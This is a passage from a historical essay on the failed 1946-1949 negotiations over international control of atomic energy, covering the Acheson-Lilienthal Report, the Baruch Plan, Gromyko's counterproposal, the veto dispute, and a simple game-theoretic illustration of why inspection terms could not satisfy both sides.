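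Barnard and colleagues wrote that no known method could make an effective bomb from denatured material. A country that wanted to use it would first have to build a separation plant, smaller than Oak Ridge but still a large undertaking. They thought a government that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

The State Department published the report on 28 March, and many readers took denaturing to be a complete safeguard. To correct this, Groves called together twelve Manhattan Project scientists, whose statement appears in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a State Department press release of 9 April. They agreed that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. But if the plant already existed, a country could have bombs within months,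 so it would be unwise to count on even a year's delay without being reasonably sure that no such plants existed.

They also contradicted the report on a more basic point, writing that denatured material could in some cases still make a bomb, although a much weaker one. Oppenheimer and Thomas both signed this statement, twelve days after their own report was published. The signatories still expected denaturing to play a helpful part in the plan, and the consultants had warned that new developments might change the position. But the report had given the public a more reassuring picture than the consultants were prepared to defend.

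Denaturing later proved effective for uranium but not for plutonium. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 cannot make a practical bomb, and most power reactors now run on such a mixture. Wu's 1972 claim that nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice is therefore too strong for uranium. In 1962, however, the United States successfully tested a bomb made from plutonium that it classed as reactor-grade, with more plutonium-240 than weapon designers prefer.

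Without denatured plutonium, many of the power reactors that the consultants wanted to leave to individual countries would have counted as dangerous. The Authority would then have had to run even more of the world's power supply, or rely more on the kind of inspection the consultants distrusted.

### The stages

The November declaration had called for safeguards at each step, and Acheson's committee insisted on a gradual transition to international control. In its letter accompanying the report, the committee described how American disclosures could keep pace with the Authority's work.

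| Point reached | What the United States would disclose | What the Authority would take over |
|---|---|---|
| Debate in the United Nations and national legislatures | Enough theory to judge whether the plan could work | Nothing |
| Countries establish the Authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge | Raw materials |
| The Authority is ready to produce fissile material | Industrial methods | Production plants |
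| Last stage | How to build a bomb | Research on explosives |

Control of raw materials had to come first, because every later check depended on knowing where the uranium was. Most of the remaining timetable was open to negotiation. Barnard and colleagues argued that the order and timing of the steps might determine whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked once in place.

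The committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country able to build a bomb in five years, though it seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could do it that quickly. The consultants added that the information was mainly theoretical. A panel of wartime laboratory heads had already recommended releasing all of it eventually, with or without international control.

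These estimates took no account of espionage. The plan kept the design of the bomb for the last stage, but Fuchs had already given it to Gold in June 1945. Moscow therefore had less to gain from the early disclosures than the committee feared, and the promise of later ones was a weaker inducement than it appeared.

The consultants also reassured American readers that their country would be safe if the plan broke down. Throughout the transition, the United States would still have atomic plants on its territory and be well placed to make bombs. This gave Moscow a reason to be suspicious of the stages.

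### No date and no penalties

In September Stimson had been willing to stop making bombs as soon as Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. Six months later Acheson's committee would not name a date for stopping. It acknowledged in its letter that production would have to end at some stage, but said that the plan did not require the United States to stop when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began work. The government would decide later, in light of the world situation.

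The rapid shrinking of the American armed forces was one reason for caution. By April 1946 the Army had discharged nearly seven million people, and Wu cites the argument that this made the bomb more important to American defence. The government was offering to give up its atomic monopoly just as it was coming to depend on the bomb. Byrnes did not commit himself to the offer, and his foreword presented the report as a basis for public discussion rather than a statement of policy.

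The consultants were also vague about what would follow a violation. They had designed the system to give clear warnings early enough for other countries to act, "alone or in concert". But they set no penalties and did not say who would decide on them. They suggested that the Security Council might oversee the Authority, but did not address the veto. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose in March to present the American plan to the UNAEC, thought a treaty without punishment was worthless and set out to add penalties.

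## The Baruch Plan, the Soviet counterproposal and the negotiation

Truman asked Baruch to represent the United States on 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent its report to Byrnes, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch was seventy-five and had made a fortune in finance and advised presidents of both parties. He had played no part in the atomic project, and Truman chose him mainly because Congress trusted him.

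Congress was then drafting a law on atomic energy, and many members wanted strict limits on what the government could tell other countries. Wu reports that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing. In return, Baruch assured the committee in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress. His appointment made the Senate more likely to approve a treaty, but he had made these promises before he met a Soviet negotiator.

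### What Baruch changed

Baruch's advisers included two bankers, John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, and a mining engineer, Fred Searls. Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which he feared would reduce him to a "messenger boy", and was satisfied only when Truman and Byrnes agreed to consider his own views. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants declined to continue under him, partly so that they could criticize him if they disagreed. Hancock had not wanted the consultants to stay, because he thought scientists were too inflexible for politics.

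At first Baruch wanted to propose abolishing all weapons, because he thought only total disarmament could guarantee safety. Byrnes told him this would be a serious mistake, and a senator advised him to keep to his assignment. Wu suggests that Baruch, once limited to atomic energy, looked for the most secure form of control he could get in that field.

Baruch first changed the consultants' proposal that the Authority own and run every uranium mine in the world. Searls thought this would be difficult to manage, and mining executives went to Baruch to argue against it. Hancock pointed out that some countries produced uranium as a by-product of other mining and would not give up a mine their economy depended on. Baruch's group preferred to license private mines, and chose the word "dominion" for the Authority's power over raw materials. The Authority would own the uranium once it was out of the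 ground, but a country could keep the mine.

The mining experts were right about the ore, but the change weakened the consultants' "red light", the rule that any mine outside the Authority was illegal. If some national mines were legal, inspectors would have to check how much ore each one produced and where it went. Acheson told Hancock that the Soviets would not accept more inspection in place of ownership. Hancock disagreed, and they did not settle the matter.

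Baruch also wanted the Authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks. The consultants had also put a survey first, but much more now depended on the results. Baruch told the UNAEC that the form of control would vary with the type of deposit, and that nobody could plan production fairly until all the deposits were known. For Stalin, who was urgently looking for uranium, an early survey meant that foreign geologists would arrive in the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs.

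Baruch's most important addition was punishment for five offences: illegally having or using a bomb, illegally having or separating material for one, seizing the Authority's plants, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. The treaty would fix penalties in advance, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch also suggested that individuals could be held responsible, as at the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders.

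Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed the penalties. When Baruch consulted the military chiefs, General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, though General Carl Spaatz of the air forces supported them. Baruch pressed Byrnes for penalties and finally obtained Truman's approval for them and for removing the veto.

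### The speeches of 14 and 19 June

Baruch presented the plan at the opening session of the UNAEC on 14 June 1946, and began by telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He said that once a control system was working and punishments for violations were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy. The Authority's charter would set the stages of this change, but he did not say how long they would take or at which stage the United States would dispose of its bombs.

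Baruch had little freedom to offer more generous terms. According to State Department records, he told colleagues that Senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg had been most emphatic about proceeding by stages. In July Truman wrote to him that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a draft convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons. According to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the speech, governments would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators severely. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and the other on how to make sure countries obeyed the ban. He rejected any weakening of the veto.

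| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors | Authority runs dangerous plants and has "dominion" over ore; countries may keep some mines | No international ownership |
| Inspection | Limited, and mostly part of the Authority's other work | Much the same, with guaranteed access for inspectors | A committee would study methods after the ban |
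| Sanctions | None specified | Penalties fixed in advance for five offences | National criminal laws; a committee would study other sanctions |
| Veto | Not discussed | Could not protect a violator | Unchanged |
| Stages | Control of ore first, bomb design last; no dates | Set out in the charter; no dates | Ban first, control afterwards |
| Existing bombs | United States decides later when to stop production | Production ends and bombs go once control works | Destroyed within three months |

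Wu quotes the historian Joseph Nogee, who judged that Gromyko's proposals "constituted no plan at all" because they left the form of control vague. That judgment is fair, although Baruch was equally vague about when the Americans would give up their bombs.

The two governments disagreed more deeply about whether disarmament or inspection should come first. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its whole stockpile, nine bombs or fewer in 1946, before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period.

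Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, answered Gromyko in July with a list of weapons bans that had failed, from poisoned wells to explosive projectiles, as Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports. But a ban without inspection had some precedent. Summerscales points to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons without any means of enforcement, and which the major powers largely observed in the Second World War. The comparison only partly helps Gromyko, because the Protocol let countries keep their gas and retaliate if another cheated, whereas countries that complied with his plan would have had no bombs to retaliate with.

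### The argument over the veto

Baruch told the UNAEC that governments had renounced weapons before without any guarantee that others would do the same, and that the public would not trust another such promise. He argued that a country needed more than words before it gave up a winning weapon, and that a treaty preserving the veto would let the strongest violators escape punishment.

He also argued that there would be no time for long discussions, saying, "The bomb does not wait upon debate." A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch estimated the warning time at three months to a year. The consultants had also estimated about a year, but they thought that was enough time for other countries to attack with conventional weapons.

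Baruch's argument about time was the weaker part of his case. Even three months is long enough for the Security Council to meet and vote, and he acknowledged in the same speech that presumably no country would start a war with only one bomb. The serious problem with a veto was that it could stop the Council from acting at all.

Acheson and Lilienthal accepted Baruch's complaint that their plan was only a warning device, but they replied that absolute security was unattainable. If a great power seriously broke the treaty, the only punishment strong enough to stop it would be war, whatever the voting rule. Other governments would go to war if they thought the danger justified it and believed they could win, and a majority vote at the United Nations could not force them to.

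The columnist Walter Lippmann made this argument in public, and Henry Wallace made it in a letter to Truman in July. Wallace thought the veto was irrelevant because once a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by declaring war.

The American delegation came close to conceding the point. In a memorandum to the UNAEC on 12 July, it cited Article 51 of the Charter, which allows countries to defend themselves against armed attack without waiting for the Security Council. It suggested that the atomic treaty might define certain preparations for an attack as an attack. Other countries could then lawfully act against a violator even if the violator vetoed a resolution in the Council.

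Baruch's rule would have been more useful against a small country protected by a great power than against a great power itself. Economic sanctions might stop a small country from running an illegal plant, and without the rule its protector could veto them. But Baruch was mainly concerned with the great powers. Under the version he submitted in December, the permanent members would agree not to use their vetoes to shield a violator, and a government that had already broken its promise not to build bombs might well break this agreement too.

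Giving up the veto would also have hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States. The Council needed seven votes out of eleven to act, so a country without a veto needed four others on its side to block a decision. The Soviet Union could count on Poland and hardly anyone else, while the United States usually had a comfortable majority. Gromyko could therefore expect the rule to apply in practice only to his own country and its friends.

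Baruch replied that the exception to the veto covered only atomic energy and that countries would accept it freely. In October he said that every treaty limits sovereignty to some extent and that governments sign because they gain something in return. This was a good legal answer, but without a veto the Soviet Union could still be outvoted.

The United States had insisted on a veto when it helped write the Charter in 1945, because the administration would not let others send American troops into action without its consent. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that all the great powers still felt this way. Baruch was asking for a concession that his own government would probably have refused in any other field.

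Even officials who wanted strong enforcement could doubt whether this was the time to discuss it. Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, advised Acheson on 27 June that it was unwise to raise enforcement yet and that the talks should keep to the functions of an international authority. Wu cites a similar criticism made later by Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on these negotiations at the State Department. Bechhoefer thought Baruch had given the Soviets the wrong reason to oppose the plan, because they could defend the Charter instead of explaining what kind of inspection they would accept.

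### Bikini, Congress and the Soviet rejection

On 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the American military exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It set off a second under water on 25 July. The military wanted to find out what atomic bombs did to warships, and it had begun planning the tests before Truman appointed Baruch. Wu thinks the tests may still have made the Soviets doubt American promises to give up the weapon. They certainly made it easy for Soviet officials to argue that the United States was still preparing to use it.

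Between the two tests, Gromyko told a committee of the UNAEC that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) dates his statement to 24 July but wrongly places it in the Security Council.

A week later he clarified part of his plan. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he denied that the Soviet Union wanted each country to deal with violators by itself, and said that the Security Council could also act and impose sanctions if necessary. But he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among countries could really guarantee peace. This left unclear what a government should do if it suspected another of not cooperating.

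On 26 July Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put American atomic work under a civilian commission. Some supporters of civilian control had argued that a military programme would make the United States look more interested in bombs than in an agreement. The act also provided that a treaty approved by Congress would override any conflicting provisions in the act.

The act's rules on information were less encouraging, because they barred the government from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards were in place. Unless a treaty changed the rule, the United States could not give the Authority the industrial methods promised in the Acheson–Lilienthal stages until Congress agreed that the safeguards worked. The act also made it illegal to give Britain the help with atomic plants that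 the British believed Roosevelt had promised.

### Could control work?

With the political talks stuck, the delegates asked the UNAEC's Scientific and Technical Committee whether effective control was possible. The committee reported on 2 October that it found no basis in the available scientific facts "for supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible". It identified the points between the mine and the finished fuel where a country could divert material, but did not recommend a safeguard for each.

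This double negative meant that the scientists knew of no technical reason why control must fail. They had not shown that any particular plan would work, and they refused to judge whether governments would accept one. Most of their information came from two American documents, the Smyth Report and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The Soviet member called the information limited and incomplete, and the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional".

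The finding still made it hard to claim that science made control impossible. Another committee then described safeguards for individual activities. Its members recognized that searching for secret plants would be the hardest part politically, because inspectors would need to visit sites that a government had not declared.

### Skobeltsyn's letter and the cables to Stalin

Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria on 12 October to urge a more active policy. Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) describes his complaint that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether.

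A private conversation that month suggested that the two sides disagreed about more than tactics. Arkady Sobolev, a Soviet diplomat, told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that Moscow was not interested in the Baruch proposals and wanted to follow its own policies without outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that the Soviets would not accept international inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. The Department of Energy account of this exchange relies on Lindsay's memorandum of 21 October, so it gives only the American side.

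The Soviet Union soon changed its public position. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". The next day Molotov called on the UN General Assembly to reduce armaments and ban atomic weapons. His proposal, which he had cleared with Stalin by cable two days earlier, did not mention inspection. He condemned the Baruch Plan as a way of preserving the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

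The Americans quickly attacked this omission. On 7 November Molotov proposed to Stalin that they add permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later. He wanted a temporary set of inspectors for general arms reductions and a permanent set for atomic energy. In late November he approved a small change to the wording.

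The cables are good evidence that Stalin personally followed the dispute over inspection and accepted inspection in principle within a month of Skobeltsyn's letter. Holloway thinks the two were probably connected. But the new wording did not say where inspectors could go, and it tied them to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In early December, Molotov advised Stalin to accept an American draft on arms reduction as a basis, with changes that put more emphasis on banning atomic weapons. Stalin agreed, and on 14 December a General Assembly committee unanimously adopted a text with most of Molotov's wording. Both governments could vote for disarmament and control in general terms while the UNAEC remained deadlocked over the details.

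### The vote of 30 December

In November the UNAEC had decided to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. Baruch submitted his proposed conclusions on 5 December, and Gromyko sent the full text to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). The conclusions included free access for inspectors, the disposal of existing bombs and the clause on the veto. A less noticed provision would have let the UNAEC decide when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union was heavily outnumbered there, so a majority friendly to the United States could have judged when the Americans had to move to the next stage.

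Baruch's plan would also have banned the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. Baruch wanted the ban and the control system in a single treaty, arguing that a separate ban could not protect the countries that obeyed it. When Soviet officials complained that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, they meant that it did not do so before setting up controls.

On 30 December the UNAEC approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The votes in favour came from nine of the Security Council's eleven members and from Canada, which was not on the Council. But the report was only a recommendation, and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Council.

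Several accounts get the vote wrong. The Department of Energy, Gosling and Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, date it to 31 December, probably because the letter sending the report to the UN Security Council has that date. nuremberg.media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021) implies that the Security Council turned the plan down in December, but the Council had not yet considered it.

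Baruch and his staff then resigned, saying that Warren Austin, the American representative at the United Nations, should take over in the Security Council. Baruch had won the vote with his terms on the veto intact. Williams quotes his belief that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it".

### The talks of 1947 to 1949

In March 1947 the Security Council sent the question back to the UNAEC, which spent part of the year on twelve Soviet amendments to its first report. One amendment would have allowed the control body to make some decisions by majority vote. Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have explored this offer, because it moved the argument from the veto to the much less sensitive question of the control body's daily work. Wu blames Baruch for refusing, but Baruch had already resigned. His successors held to the same position, and the UNAEC did not accept the amendments.

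Another Soviet amendment called for the destruction of all finished and unfinished atomic weapons, but the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The majority preferred "disposal", which meant taking the bombs apart and using their fissile material for peaceful purposes. The American delegate argued that the real danger was the material, since a country that kept it could make new bombs. The Soviets agreed that nobody should destroy the material, but refused to discuss its control separately from the destruction of the weapons.

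On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union presented its most detailed proposals on inspection. It would accept inspections of declared plants at regular intervals, but not inspectors stationed permanently in a country. The State Department thought this amounted mostly to checking accounts and reports, and the majority complained that the Soviet position virtually ignored undeclared plants.

The proposals went well beyond what Gromyko had offered a year earlier, but under them a government could still show inspectors its civilian reactors while building bombs elsewhere.

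The majority responded by working out its own plan in greater detail. The UNAEC's second report, of September 1947, described the Authority's ownership as a trust held for all the member countries. It made 21 proposals on inspection, including rules on when inspectors would need a warrant. It also kept the consultants' idea that the treaty should settle where plants and stockpiles would go. Ten countries again voted in favour and Poland abstained, but this time the Soviet Union voted against.

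A plan to divide production by quota raised the old dispute over what should come first. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarizes a November 1948 draft directive to the Soviet delegation. The directive held that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons, but the British and Americans disagreed. A quota would have limited each country's production without settling what would happen to the bombs the United States already had.

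In its third report, in May 1948, the UNAEC declared an impasse and asked to suspend its work. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all three reports. That August the State Department's *United States Views on the United Kingdom Aide-Mémoire of August 2, 1948* (1948) agreed with the British that the basic problem was now Soviet conduct in general, not just atomic energy. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan that autumn by forty votes to six, with four abstentions, but the vote was not binding.

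The Assembly insisted that the talks continue, and they lasted until November 1949, two months after Truman announced the Soviet test. In January 1952 the Assembly created a Disarmament Commission. According to an American government summary published by ICAAD, an advocacy group, the Soviet Union proposed the next day that a ban on atomic weapons and strict international control take effect at the same time. This proposal dropped Gromyko's 1946 demand that the ban come first.

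## Why no agreement was reached

In January 1952 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that a ban on atomic weapons come before any system of control, but there was still no agreement. The order of the steps therefore cannot explain the whole failure, although it gave critics of the American plan their best argument.

### Two Soviet cards

In his letter to Truman of July 1946, Henry Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game. The Soviet Union held only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The American hand included a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and air bases across half the globe. Yet the United States was asking the Soviets to show both cards at once, and telling them that "after we have seen her cards we will decide whether we want to continue". Zaidi and Dafoe, who take this passage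 from *The Winning Weapon*, Gregg Herken's history of American atomic policy, agree with Wallace that an early survey of Soviet uranium would have let the United States collect valuable information and then walk away.

*Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, also focused on the stages in its first detailed attack on Baruch's plan, asking why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the transition.

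The Soviet concessions would also have been harder to reverse. The United States could replace a dismantled bomb as long as it had the plants, but once the Americans knew where the Soviet Union's uranium was, the Soviet Union could not make that secret again.

In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, an abridged text of his letter, Wallace (1946) asked how Americans would feel if the Soviets alone had the bomb, and also had 10,000-mile bombers and bases within a thousand miles of the American coast. He wanted a treaty with "a definite sequence of events". According to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, he thought the United States should seek an agreement even though Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up.

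Truman was unimpressed by the letter. In a note of 17 September, transcribed by the Truman Library (1946), he recalled telling his staff that Wallace had sent him "a great political document". The letter became public that week, and on 20 September Truman demanded Wallace's resignation. On 2 October Baruch told reporters that Wallace's account of the plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion", according to an editor's note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" position had created the impasse. The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* reported Baruch's claim that Wallace had admitted his errors in private and then failed to sign a statement saying so. Wallace denied that he had misread anything, according to the editor's note.

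Wallace was right that the United States had kept a great deal of freedom to stop partway. Acheson's committee had left the date for ending bomb production to the American government, and the Atomic Energy Act let Congress judge when safeguards were good enough to release industrial information. But Baruch could fairly object to the words "we will decide", because a treaty would have set the stages in advance.

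The United States replied that the Soviet sequence was worse, because disarming first would leave no protection against cheating. A treaty could have narrowed the gap by pairing the steps, for example by stopping American production on the day the uranium survey began, but neither government proposed this.

### How much access was enough?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why countries fail to limit their weapons, because a suspected country could in principle prove its innocence by opening every site to inspectors. They think countries refuse to do this because the inspectors would also learn things that would help an enemy in a war.

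Their model has two countries, one that might arm in secret and one that wants to prevent it. The second can offer the first a better settlement of their disputes in return for not arming, or it can attack or build up its own forces. An agreement that relies on inspectors has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency:** inspectors need enough access to make secret arming a bad bet.
- **Security:** inspectors must not learn so much that their own side would do better to break the agreement and exploit what they had found.

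The first condition sets a minimum level of access and the second a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

This example uses invented numbers and is far simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, which covers many rounds of bargaining. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors would discover a secret bomb programme in time to stop it. More access raises *p*. Suppose a country gains 60 points if it cheats successfully and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. Its expected gain from cheating is 60(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 60 − 80*p*, so cheating stops being worthwhile when *p* reaches 0.75.

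Suppose also that the inspecting country gets 60 points from keeping the agreement and 20 + 80*p* from breaking it. The second figure rises with *p* because inspectors with more access find more targets and weaknesses. Breaking the agreement is no better for the country than keeping it as long as *p* is 0.5 or lower.

| Access (*p*) | Gain from cheating (60 − 80*p*) | Value of breaking the agreement (20 + 80*p*) | Transparency condition | Security condition |
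|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 40 | Fails | Met |
| 0.5 | 20 | 60 | Fails | Just met |
| 0.6 | 12 | 68 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.75 | 0 | 80 | Just met | Fails |
| 1 | −20 | 100 | Met | Fails |

No level of access meets both conditions. At a compromise level of 0.6, the inspected country would still want to cheat and the inspecting country would already want to attack.

If inspectors learned less about targets, so that breaking the agreement was worth only 20 + 50*p*, the maximum would rise to 0.8, and any level of access from 0.75 to 0.8 would work. If they learned nothing of military use, there would be no maximum, and even a country that stood to gain 600 points from cheating would comply once *p* reached about 0.97. Coe and Vaynman also conclude from their full model that countries could always reach an agreement if inspection had no military side effects, however tempting it was to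 cheat. Their appendix extends the model to two countries that can both arm, as the United States and the Soviet Union could, and the main results still hold.

Zaidi and Dafoe apply this argument to 1946. Coe and Vaynman's own Cold War evidence starts in 1951, with a CIA report that more thorough inspection would make concealment harder for the Soviets but risk exposing more American secrets.

Verifying an agreement in 1946 would have required extensive access for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero weapons needs closer checking than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when nobody else has any. Access was also needed because American intelligence could learn very little about the Soviet programme from outside.

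The Soviet Union could safely accept only a little inspection. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be most dangerous to a state that controls its press and keeps the relevant sites close to its other secrets. Beria's political police helped run the atomic project, and prisoners worked in some of its mines, so geologists looking for uranium would also have seen many other things the state kept secret.

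A map of Soviet atomic plants would also have shown an attacker what to bomb. Wallace's letter mentions military men who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe name Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Truman never adopted such a policy, but Stalin could not be sure that he or a later president would not.

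The Americans also had to hide how few bombs they had, which inspectors would have found out. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar fear in Britain between the wars. The head of the Navy worried that arms inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop believing in British protection.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party might ease the conflict by carrying out the inspections. The Atomic Development Authority could have done this, since its staff would have worked for no single country. But Skobeltsyn, the physicist advising the Soviet delegation, expected the Authority to be American in practice.

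Better instruments can also help. In the 1980s American negotiators devised a sensor for use at a Soviet missile factory. It could detect a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones, and it helped make possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Nobody had a comparable device for uranium in 1946.

Nobody can calculate how much inspection was needed in 1946 to detect cheating, or how much Stalin could safely have allowed. The best clue is the Soviet offer of June 1947 to accept periodic inspection of declared plants. This was apparently as much access as Stalin thought safe, and the majority on the UNAEC thought it too little to catch a cheat. The theory would predict such a gap, but the gap would also have existed if Stalin simply wanted to finish his bomb without interference.

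### Stalin's bomb

Stalin ordered the crash programme almost ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and he did not slow it during the talks. About forty years later, Gromyko said he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". In his Wilson Center article, Holloway quotes both remarks from a 2009 book by Gromyko's son Anatoly.

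Gromyko knew the Soviet position as well as any diplomat, but he had conducted the failed talks and so had a reason to present their failure as inevitable. He was giving his own judgment, not reporting anything Stalin had told him. His second remark complicates the first. If Stalin kept building partly because he expected Truman to keep the American bombs, we cannot tell from Gromyko's evidence what Stalin would have done if Truman had given them up.

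The crash programme is not conclusive either, since a government that hoped for an agreement might still have built a bomb in case the talks failed, as the Americans went on doing. But other evidence makes it unlikely that the Soviet government hoped for one. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin opposed foreign missions in the Soviet Union, and that by scientific exchange he meant obtaining American knowledge. He does not seem to have greatly feared the bomb or an arms race, because he thought he could catch up or make up the difference with larger conventional forces. In more than three years of talks, his diplomats never made a detailed offer that would have let inspectors search freely for undeclared plants.

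The cables of late 1946 do not show that Stalin and Molotov thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Holloway accepts that both men followed the negotiation closely, but he warns against drawing that conclusion from their attention. They also wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly, so it made sense for them to attack Baruch's plan and offer a coherent alternative, whether or not they expected anyone to accept it.

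### American reluctance and the long lead

Zaidi and Dafoe give three reasons why many American officials were reluctant to give up the bomb. American forces were shrinking and could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Europe without atomic weapons. Some officials thought the monopoly gave them leverage, however briefly it lasted. Most also thought the United States would keep it for years and could stay ahead afterwards.

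Clinton Anderson, the Secretary of Agriculture, doubted that the Soviets could develop a bomb and credited Americans with a unique genius for technology, according to an archive's summary of his letter to Truman, *Pages 10-14 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). Groves was still making a similar argument in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1948, when he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. In November 1946 the US air force dismissed reports in the Berlin press that the Soviets were copying its B-29 bomber. The Soviets showed three of the copies at an air display near Moscow the next year.

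An official who expected a lead of twenty years had little reason to give it up for a control system that might fail. The diplomat George Kennan thought diplomacy, conflict or perhaps a Soviet collapse might delay or stop a Soviet bomb. Some physicists, above all Edward Teller, believed the United States could extend its lead by building a far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

Other officials did not share this confidence. Wallace, as Secretary of Commerce, told Truman that no substantial scientific secrets were holding other countries back, according to *Pages 76-78 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). Bush, Conant and Patterson also expected other countries to catch up, and the government formally proposed to give up its bombs. But Zaidi and Dafoe argue that much of the American support for control was shallow. Baruch and his team, for example, wanted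 an agreement only if it required no substantial American compromise. Citing the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, Zaidi and Dafoe add that American officials wanted to make sure the Soviets took the blame if the talks failed.

This explains why the American terms were so cautious. It explains the failure itself less well, because Moscow refused before anyone could find out whether Truman and the Senate would go through with the deal. Overconfidence about a long American monopoly cannot have been decisive either, because Truman did not make a more generous offer after the Soviet test ended that belief. In January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

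### Secrecy, spies and trust

Both sides had reason to distrust each other over the bomb, since the United States and Britain had hidden it from their Soviet ally and the Soviet Union had spied on them. Historians disagree about how much the discovery of the spying affected American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Katherine Sibley's *Red Spies in America* for the view that the discovery undermined trust in the Soviet Union, and Herken for the opposite view.

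The dates support Herken's account of the president's policy. Truman learned of the Canadian spy ring at the end of September 1945, but he still joined the call for international control in November, and Byrnes sought Soviet agreement in Moscow in December. The State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report the month after the first Canadian arrests became public.

Sibley's argument is more convincing about Congress and the public. The arrests came while Congress was drafting the Atomic Energy Act, and they must have helped those who wanted strict limits on information. But in December, when the public knew nothing about the Canadian case, Vandenberg had already demanded that safeguards come before disclosure. The most damaging spy, Fuchs, did not come under suspicion until 1949, when the talks were practically over, so his case cannot have caused the deadlock.

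The effect of American secrecy on Stalin is harder to judge. He had known since early in the war that his allies were hiding the project from him, and Bohr had predicted that Stalin would conclude the project was aimed at him too. Soviet diplomats did not press this grievance, but they could hardly have done so without revealing that their country had spied. Wartime secrecy also affected American thinking. Anderson's letter to Truman asked why the Soviet Union had been left out of the project during the war, presumably to suggest that Roosevelt had not trusted it either.

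### What historians conclude

Truman's *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* called the ten votes for the American plan "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The votes came mostly from American allies and countries friendly to the United States. They showed that those countries could accept the plan, but were little evidence of whether it was fair to the Soviet Union.

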